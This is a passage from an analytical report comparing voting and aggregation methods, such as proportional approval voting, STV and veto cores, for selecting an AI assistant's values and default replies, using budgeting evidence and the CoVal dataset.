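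STV never dropped an option that a large enough group ranked first. Approval voting can't guarantee this because its ballots don't record first choices. But STV was far more likely to elect an option that at least half of the voters ranked last. That risk is acceptable for a menu of personalities, but serious for a list of values that shape every reply.

### Evidence from participatory budgeting

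City budgets provide evidence from real participants. In their experiment with online workers, Fairstein and colleagues also compared equal shares with the usual count, which funds the projects with the highest totals until the money runs out. They drew 40 voters at random for each of the six ballot formats, counted the votes both ways, and repeated this 200 times.

Equal shares funded almost the same projects whichever ballot people used, and its result rarely changed when Fairstein and colleagues counted only a quarter to a half of the votes. Under the usual count, the winners often changed with the ballot and with the sample of votes. Neither method consistently gave voters more of what they wanted in total.

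This suggests that a proportional count makes the choice of ballot less risky for a developer. But some of the stability may come from differences in the projects' costs. Equal shares rarely funded expensive projects, so cheap ones may have won whichever ballot was used. Values don't differ in cost, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with projects that cost the same. Fairstein and colleagues also concede that the usual count is easier to explain.

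The Swiss city of Aarau used equal shares to allocate a real budget of 50,000 francs in June 2023. According to *Aarau Stadtidee 2023*, about 1,800 people voted on 33 projects. Each voter had ten points to distribute, subject to the minimum spread described earlier, so Aarau combined a cumulative ballot with a proportional count.

Maharjan, Majumdar and Pournaras (2024) report in *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises* that equal shares funded 17 projects in Aarau, while the usual count would have funded seven from the same votes. The 17 came from every district, but the usual count would have chosen only city-wide projects and ones in the central district. However, under equal shares the city gave up the third most popular project, and most of the winners were cheap.

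Maharjan and colleagues recounted 345 other budget votes under equal shares. Public space, urban greenery and public transport lost on average 5 to 7 percentage points of their share of spending, while welfare, education and culture gained. The voters had expected the usual count, and residents might have proposed different projects under another rule.

A developer that used a proportional count would also have to leave out some popular values and explain why. In the 60/40 case, two options with 60 supporters each would lose to two with 40 each.

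### Keeping values out

Justified representation doesn't keep out values that people dislike, so an organiser may also want to run Aziz and colleagues' version of the proportional veto test, which is designed for sets.

Their test gives groups of voters vetoes according to their size. With *n* voters, *m* options and *k* places, each veto takes slightly more than *n*/(*m* − *k* + 1) voters. In the 60/40 case that is 100/6, or about 17 people, so the 60 get three vetoes and the 40 get two. If each side ranks the other's options last, the 60 veto three of options 6 to 10 and the 40 veto two of options 1 to 5. That leaves three of options 1 to 5 and two of options 6 to 10, the same split as under PAV.

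The result changes if there are also five bland options that everybody ranks below their own side's five but above the other side's. A veto now takes just over 9 people, so the 60 have six vetoes and the 40 have four. The 60 strike out all five of the minority's favourites and one bland option, and the 40 strike out four of the majority's favourites. That leaves one majority favourite and four bland options.

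If nobody marks the bland options as acceptable, PAV still chooses three values from one side and two from the other. Everyone then gets something they accept and at least two values from the other side. Under the veto test, people avoid most of what they like least, but the 40 get nothing they accept. If everybody marks the bland options as acceptable, top-k approval and PAV both choose all five. The wording of the approval question therefore strongly affects whether a list of values is bland or mixed.

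Another weakness of guarantees based on rankings has been that they protect only groups whose members all rank the same options on top. Suppose 24 of the 40 rank option 1 first, ahead of their own five, and the other 16 rank it last. The 16 are too few to claim a place, and electing option 1 satisfies the 24's claim. Under the older guarantee, the 40 are then not assured of getting any of options 6 to 10.

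Micha and Kizilkaya (2026) prove a more robust guarantee in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*. A group loses at most one place for each outside option that disrupts its agreement. The 40 would otherwise have a claim to two places, but option 1 disrupts their agreement, so they keep a claim to one. STV meets this guarantee. Real groups rarely agree perfectly, so this guarantee is more useful to an organiser than the older version.

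### Values that conflict

Proportional counts treat the options as separate items, even though values can contradict each other. Suppose option 1 is "Give your own view on moral questions" and option 6 is "Keep your opinions to yourself". A set that contains both would represent both sides, but an assistant couldn't follow it. In Anthropic's training method, a grader applying one principle would reward replies that a grader applying the other would reject. Aziz and colleagues warn that when participants are polarised, proportional representation may force contradictory points into a joint statement.

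Sometimes the organiser can avoid the problem without lowering the PAV score. PAV gives the same score to all 100 sets that contain three of options 1 to 5 and two of options 6 to 10. Only 24 of those sets contain both option 1 and option 6, so the organiser can choose from the other 76. If all ten options were positions in the same dispute, no set would avoid the problem. The poll would then be about a single default, and the organiser should ask about it in a separate question.

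Peters, in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests sharing out decisions instead of principles. Suppose 60 percent of the people who rate an assistant's replies dislike emojis and 40 percent like them. If the developer counts the ratings for each prompt separately, the majority wins every time and the assistant never uses emojis. A proportional rule takes into account how often each person has already got their way, so it would favour emojis on about 40 percent of prompts.

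That is a decent compromise for emojis, but an assistant that gave its opinion on abortion in 40 percent of conversations would seem erratic. Sharing out decisions also makes no sense for questions of fact, and Peters acknowledges that it isn't clear what proportionality should mean when ratings mix correctness with taste.

Long lists make conflicts more likely. The threshold for justified representation falls as the number of places rises. With 95 places, as in Anthropic's exercise, it is just over 1 percent of participants. A group that small could claim a place for a principle that nearly everyone else rejects. Requiring a minimum share of participants to accept each principle would prevent this, but a minimum of one half would also remove every option that the 40 accept. A minimum of a quarter would keep out fringe principles and leave the 40 their two places.

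### Judging the document as a whole

A list of popular values may not make a popular document, even when no two of the values conflict. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each, which language models had drafted from human feedback. One method inferred principles from which of two replies people had preferred. The other, which Bell and colleagues developed, also used people's written reasons and general statements about how AI should behave.

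Of 51 people shown both documents, 41 personally preferred the one from the new method, and 40 preferred it for governing AI across the United States. Another 50 people each rated six individual principles, three from each document, without seeing the rest. Average agreement was 4.4 out of 5 for principles from the preferred document and 4.6 for those from the other, but the difference was not statistically significant.

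People's reasons help explain the contrast. When choosing between the documents, they mentioned factual accuracy most often, and one participant complained that only the winning document dealt with false information. Yet factuality ranked only tenth when people rated the 20 principles one by one, which gave them no way to notice what a document left out.

The questions may partly explain the contrast. People had to take a side when choosing between two documents, but they could agree with everything on a five-point scale. The study was small and compared only two documents. Still, it suggests that approval totals for individual values can be a poor guide to which list people want, especially when most values are popular and the cutoff falls among near-ties.

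Bell and colleagues describe their constitutions as candidates that the public should discuss and ratify, because the people whose views went into them never saw the finished principles. The same applies to a list of values chosen by vote.

### A procedure for choosing a set

An organiser could combine these findings as follows:

1. **Choose a set.** Fix the number of places and any minimum acceptance share before the vote, then count approval ballots with PAV. If participants also rank the options, run the veto test on the result.
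2. **Check it for conflicts.** Go through the values in pairs and write a test question on which each pair might pull in different directions. Ten values make 45 pairs, which a small team can manage, but 95 make 4,465. Where no single reply can satisfy both values, state which one takes priority, limit each to certain situations, or move to the set with the next-highest score.
3. **Ask the public to ratify it.** Show the whole document, with sample replies, to people who didn't take part in the first vote. Ask whether they could live with it and what is missing, and say beforehand what happens if they reject it.

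The ratification question should ask people whether they can live with the document, not whether they prefer it to the majority's favourite set. Given that choice, the 60 in the 60/40 case would vote for options 1 to 5 and undo the protection that PAV gave the 40. To keep that protection, the organiser must require a minimum level of acceptance in each group as well as overall. The 60 could still reject a document with two values they didn't choose. The developer would then know that the public won't accept a proportional list, and would have to look for values that both sides can accept.

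## Tests on opinions about AI behaviour

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from elections, city budgets and simulations. No study seems to have counted the same set of opinions about an assistant's behaviour by approval, cumulative voting, a runoff and single choice. A few studies have made similar comparisons. Freedman's *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) counted votes on AI replies by single choice, a runoff and two other methods, but the voters were simulated. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) compared approval with a runoff, but its voters were language-model agents voting on transport policy.

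| Study | Voters | What they judged | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitzig and colleagues | People in 19 countries | AI replies | Average position |
| Dong and colleagues | The same people | The same replies | Rules for excluding replies |
| Chooi and colleagues | A language model playing Americans | Political statements | Single choice, runoff, Borda and others |
| Freedman | Simulated jurors | AI replies | Single choice, runoff, Borda, Copeland |

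### What CoVal recorded

CoVal is the dataset from OpenAI's 2025 study, in which about 1,000 people ranked four replies to each prompt. The researchers picked the four at random from replies that a model had written to match different views of the ideal answer.

In CoVal, participants first flagged any reply they found unacceptable and explained why. They then ranked all four replies by their own preference, and again by what would be best for the world. They also rated criteria, such as presenting arguments on both sides of universal basic income, from −10 to 10. They did not rate the replies themselves, so CoVal contains nothing that resembles a cumulative ballot.

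Hitzig and colleagues' follow-up study had three replies per prompt and combined people's rankings by averaging positions. A reply that two people put first and one person put third averages 1.67, and the reply with the lowest average comes first. With complete rankings, this always gives the same order as a Borda count. OpenAI's crowd ranking therefore uses a fifth method, which counts every position on every ballot from the start.

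The full version of CoVal has about 15 criteria per prompt, and a condensed version, CoVal-core, has at most four. A language model and human reviewers produced CoVal-core by merging duplicates and keeping the criteria with the highest average ratings that didn't conflict with one another. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the result often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. One would expect this from choosing the highest averages, because a united majority can fill all four places, as it can under top-k approval.

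In one prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The condensed criteria include affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Most participants may well have wanted that, but some parents who would send this prompt would not.

In the follow-up, the full criteria correctly predicted the crowd's ranking for 75 percent of pairs of replies, and the condensed criteria did so for 76 percent. This is only weak evidence that condensing did not harm minorities, because the crowd's ranking also averages everyone together.

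### One CoVal prompt, counted three ways

CoVal's rankings and flags are public, so anyone can count them. One prompt happens to be close to the meat question: a user asks whether people should stop eating beef. Fourteen people judged these replies:

- *Balanced* sets out the considerations and leaves the decision to the individual.
- *Free choice* treats diet as a personal right that outweighs the other considerations.
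- *Heritage* defends beef as part of many cultures.
- *Stop* tells people to give up beef for the animals' sake.

One person ranked two replies joint first, so each gets half a first place.

| Reply | First places | Average position | People who didn't flag it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Balanced* | 7½ | 1.68 | 13 |
| *Free choice* | 5½ | 1.75 | 13 |
| *Heritage* | 1 | 2.86 | 10 |
| *Stop* | 0 | 3.71 | 5 |

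*Balanced* wins a single-choice vote with just over half of the first places, so it also wins a runoff in the first round. But under approval voting, if every reply without a flag counts as an approval, *balanced* and *free choice* tie at 13.

The one person who flagged *balanced* and *free choice* flagged all four replies, explaining that "we all deserve good things", and then ranked *free choice* first. This person may have misunderstood the task. Everyone else accepted both replies, so the two would still tie without that ballot.

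Whether *heritage* passes the proportional veto test depends on how one reads the flags. Ten of the 14 people didn't flag it, which looks like an acceptance share of 71 percent. But 11 of the 14 ranked both *balanced* and *free choice* above it, so it fails if everyone can help to block a reply, with a critical epsilon of 11/14 + 1/2 − 1, or 0.29. If only people who flagged a reply can help to block it, *heritage* passes, because only four people flagged it.

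The question voters are asked also matters. When the same 14 people ranked the replies by what would be best for the world, *balanced* had eight outright first places and *free choice* had three. In their personal rankings, the counts were seven and five. A shift of one or two votes means little in a group this small, but an organiser should choose between the two questions before the poll.

*Balanced* unsurprisingly did well against three more opinionated replies. CoVal's replies came from deliberately different points of view, so a developer would be unlikely to consider some of them as defaults. The four methods may agree more often on such lists than on a shortlist of plausible defaults.

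### Which replies does a public accept?

Dong and colleagues used CoVal to study what they call collective consent. Their rules remove replies from a list instead of picking a winner, and the developer can choose among those that remain. The rules can remove a reply because too few people accept it, because it comes at the disproportionate expense of a minority, or because a clearly better reply exists.

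Suppose a user asks whether to leave a secure job to start a business. The assistant could give a frank verdict (*verdict*), set out the pros and cons (*pros and cons*), suggest talking to an adviser (*adviser*) or offer encouragement (*encourage*). Ten people vote:

| People | Ranking, best first | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | *verdict*, *pros and cons*, *adviser*, *encourage* | *verdict*, *pros and cons* |
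| 3 | *verdict*, *adviser*, *pros and cons*, *encourage* | *verdict*, *adviser* |
| 4 | *encourage*, *pros and cons*, *adviser*, *verdict* | *encourage*, *pros and cons* |

An **approval threshold** of one half keeps every reply that at least five people accept. Seven people accept *pros and cons* and six accept *verdict*, so both stay.

The **disapproval veto core** is the proportional veto test, except that people can't help block a reply they accept. The four people who reject *verdict* all rank the other three replies above it. Their share of the voters (0.4) plus those replies' share of the list (0.75) is more than 1, so they can block it. Only three people accept *adviser*, but it stays because the seven who reject it agree only that *pros and cons* is better, and 0.7 + 0.25 is less than 1. This rule keeps *adviser* and *pros and cons*.

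The **approval-weighted veto core** is the stricter rule that left only C in the poll of 100. A group can block a reply if its members all reject it and

*people in the group ÷ people who accept the reply + share of the list they all prefer > 1*

Seven people reject *adviser* and three accept it, so the first term is 7/3, which is already more than 1, and *adviser* is eliminated. The three who reject *pros and cons* prefer two of the four replies to it, so its total is 3/7 + 2/4, or about 0.93. This is below 1, so *pros and cons* stays, and it is the only reply left. It also wins the approval vote, whereas *verdict* would win a single-choice vote or a runoff with six of the ten first places.

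The approval-weighted rule eliminates any reply that more people reject than accept. It also strengthens minorities, especially large ones. In a poll of 100, a united group of 20 can always keep out the quarter of the list it likes least, compared with a fifth under the unweighted rule. A group of 40 can keep out two thirds instead of two fifths. However, the rule may eliminate every reply, for example if there is none that at least half of the people accept, and the developer then needs some other way to choose.

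On 50 of the 319 CoVal prompts, the threshold kept a reply that a minority could block. On 52, the disapproval veto core kept a reply that fewer than half accept. The approval-weighted rule kept no replies of either kind, because its definition excludes them.

Neither number measures how often approval voting fails, because the threshold may keep several replies, and the one that a minority can block might not be the one with the most approvals. On 175 of the 319 prompts, at least one reply had no flags. Approval voting would choose such a reply, and nobody could block it under these rules.

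Those 175 prompts are also relevant to the third reason for exclusion, that a clearly better reply exists. On 150 of them, the threshold also kept a reply that somebody had flagged, and the approval-weighted rule did so on 132. Dong and colleagues fix this by then comparing replies in pairs. In each pair, a person counts as supporting the first reply if they accept only that one, or if they reject both but prefer it. After this step, only unflagged replies remained on those prompts.

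They also considered doubling every group's blocking power, a simpler way to guarantee majority acceptance. But on 31 of the CoVal prompts, a reply that passed under this rule would have failed if some of the people who rejected it had not voted, which would make such a poll hard to defend.

All of these results treat unflagged replies as accepted. Dong and colleagues dropped prompts where nobody had flagged a reply, so the remaining prompts are more contentious than CoVal as a whole. They also had to adjust ballots where the flags and the ranking disagreed. On a prompt about immigrants and jobs, for instance, one person flagged a reply as unacceptable and then ranked it first.

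### Runoff against single choice, with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of a runoff with single choice on written statements. In the simulation described earlier, a language model played 100 imaginary Americans and wrote one statement as each. Each voting method chose a statement using only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and the researchers then measured that choice against all 100 voters and all 100 statements. They repeated this 40 times per topic. To select the topics, they scored 13 for how polarising they were and kept the three most and three least polarising.

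The table gives the average critical epsilon, which measures how far an option is from passing the proportional veto test, so lower values are better. The Schulze method uses two-way votes and elects any option that would win all of them.

| Topic | Borda | Schulze | Runoff | Random pick | Single choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.0075 | 0.0108 | 0.0203 | 0.0609 | 0.0865 |
| Electoral College | 0.0023 | 0.0040 | 0.0233 | 0.0108 | 0.0460 |
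| Healthcare | 0.0005 | 0.0030 | 0.0063 | 0.0082 | 0.0158 |
| Policing | 0.0015 | 0.0040 | 0.0133 | 0.0103 | 0.0268 |
| Environment | 0.0014 | 0.0033 | 0.0086 | 0.0108 | 0.0142 |
| Trust in institutions | 0.0025 | 0.0033 | 0.0050 | 0.0072 | 0.0128 |

The runoff did better than single choice on every topic. On abortion, about nine of the 100 voters would have to leave the strongest blocking group before the average single-choice winner was safe from it, compared with two for the runoff's winner. On the environment, the difference was less than one voter.

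The runoff's results were still mixed. It did worse than a random pick on the Electoral College and policing, and worse than Borda and Schulze on everything. Chooi and colleagues didn't test approval or cumulative voting. Approval voting might also have done well because, like Borda and Schulze, it counts support for second choices immediately.

Single choice may also look worse in this experiment than it would in a developer's poll. When 20 voters choose among 20 statements, a statement can win with only a few votes, while with four replies on the ballot, the winner needs at least a quarter of the votes. However, Chooi and colleagues found the same order of methods, from Borda at the top to single choice at the bottom, when they tested the methods on ballots from real elections.

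The simulated voters are a bigger worry. When the researchers had the model score every statement at once, two of the three settings ranked the statements in almost exactly the reverse of the order they appeared in. The researchers settled on repeatedly asking for the ten best and ten worst remaining statements, which largely avoided this problem. The failed attempt still shows that a language model can return complete, plausible rankings that contain hardly any opinion. Also, none of the statements were about how an assistant should behave. A question about the role of AI in society was among the 13 topics considered but not the final six.

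The same experiment gives a reason not to let a model find the compromise without a vote. Chooi and colleagues asked a model to write a common-ground statement on abortion for voters who were all conservatives. Given only the topic, the model wrote statements with an average critical epsilon of 0.28, worse than 0.18 for a random pick. When the model was given descriptions of 20 of the voters, the average fell to 0.11. A rule designed for the veto test, which chose among the voters' own statements, scored 0.001.

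### Simulated jurors voting on AI replies

Freedman's study is closer to the subject of this report because the options are an assistant's replies. Each juror is a reward model, a program that predicts how much a particular person would like a reply. The people are invented members of groups from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, which Freedman simulated by giving them different weights on moral concerns such as care, equality, authority and purity. A language model writes replies that differ along moral lines, the jurors rank them, and a voting method picks one.

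Freedman tested single choice, the runoff, Borda and Copeland (which elects the option that wins the most head-to-head votes). He concludes that the voting method and the make-up of the jury can substantially affect the outcome. Some of this effect may come from mixing jurors from different centuries, who probably disagree more than a developer's public would.

Freedman uses the runoff as the main method because language models tend to write clusters of similar replies, which would split the vote under single choice. Approval voting could also handle such clusters, but these jurors produce only scores and rankings, so someone would have to decide what score counts as acceptable.

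Freedman also cites a proof that the standard way of training an assistant on pooled human feedback amounts to a Borda count. Developers who train this way are therefore using a voting method, even if they haven't thought about voting.

### How to run the missing comparison

A researcher could start with CoVal's existing data and treat each prompt as a small election with four candidates.

1. **Count single choice and the runoff** from the personal rankings, splitting a vote equally when someone ranks two replies joint first. Each prompt has only about 18 voters, so one person can change the winner. Redrawing the voters at random many times would show how often that happens.
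2. **Count approvals in two ways.** The generous count treats every reply without a flag as approved. The strict count also requires the reply to be among the person's top two. If both elect the same reply, the result doesn't depend on how one reads the flags.
3. **Estimate cumulative points** from the criteria. A person's score for a reply is the sum of their ratings for the criteria it meets. The researcher then rescales each person's scores so that everyone has ten points.
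4. **Compare the winners** on the same measures, and report how often the methods disagree.

The approval step needs two counts because a missing flag is poor evidence of approval. The instructions reserved flags for disqualifying faults, such as a safety violation or very poor quality, and participants had to explain each flag in writing. They used flags in only about 27 percent of their assessments. Someone may have left a reply unflagged even though they would hate it as the default. The strict count can still end in a tie, as it does on the beef prompt, where *balanced* and *free choice* tie again, at 12 each.

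The cumulative step is the least reliable. Ratings need rescaling because, unlike cumulative points, they have no fixed total, but there is more than one way to do it. Suppose someone's scores for four replies are 12, 8, 0 and −4:

| Method | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat negative scores as zero | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise every score by 4 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 |

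In the poll of 100, moving one point per person changed the winner from C to A, so the choice between these methods could decide the result. Neither method shows what people would do with a real budget, when giving a point to one reply means taking it from another. The researcher would also have to judge which replies meet which criteria, probably using a language model for most of these judgements.

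A convincing test therefore needs new ballots. The researcher could write four realistic replies to each prompt and randomly assign each participant one of the four ballot types. Some time later, all participants would rank the same replies and mark the ones they could live with. The researcher would use these later answers, rather than each method's own ballots, to measure what share of people accept its winner, which avoids circularity. With 400 people per ballot type, or 1,600 in all, the margin of error for the votes on each type would be about five percentage points.

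Results by group need more people than CoVal has. It includes 362 people living in the United States but only ten in Japan and eight in Switzerland. Each person judged about 18 of the nearly 1,000 prompts, so most prompts have no vote from Japan. CoVal can show how often Mexican or Dutch participants accept the winners across all prompts, but not whether they accept the winner for a particular prompt. A new study could set a minimum of 100 people per group, which would give each group a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

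For each method's winner, the researcher should report:

- the acceptance share overall and in every group, including the lowest;
- the share of each group that ranks the winner last;
- the critical epsilon, which protects groups that the researcher didn't think to define;
- the share of people who got their first choice, since a broader winner may cost some people their favourite.

The researcher should report these figures separately for the prompts on which the methods disagree. Suppose approval voting and the runoff choose different replies on one prompt in ten, and on those prompts the approval winner's acceptance share is 20 points higher. The average difference over all prompts is then only two points, which would make the choice of ballot look unimportant even on the prompts where it has a large effect.
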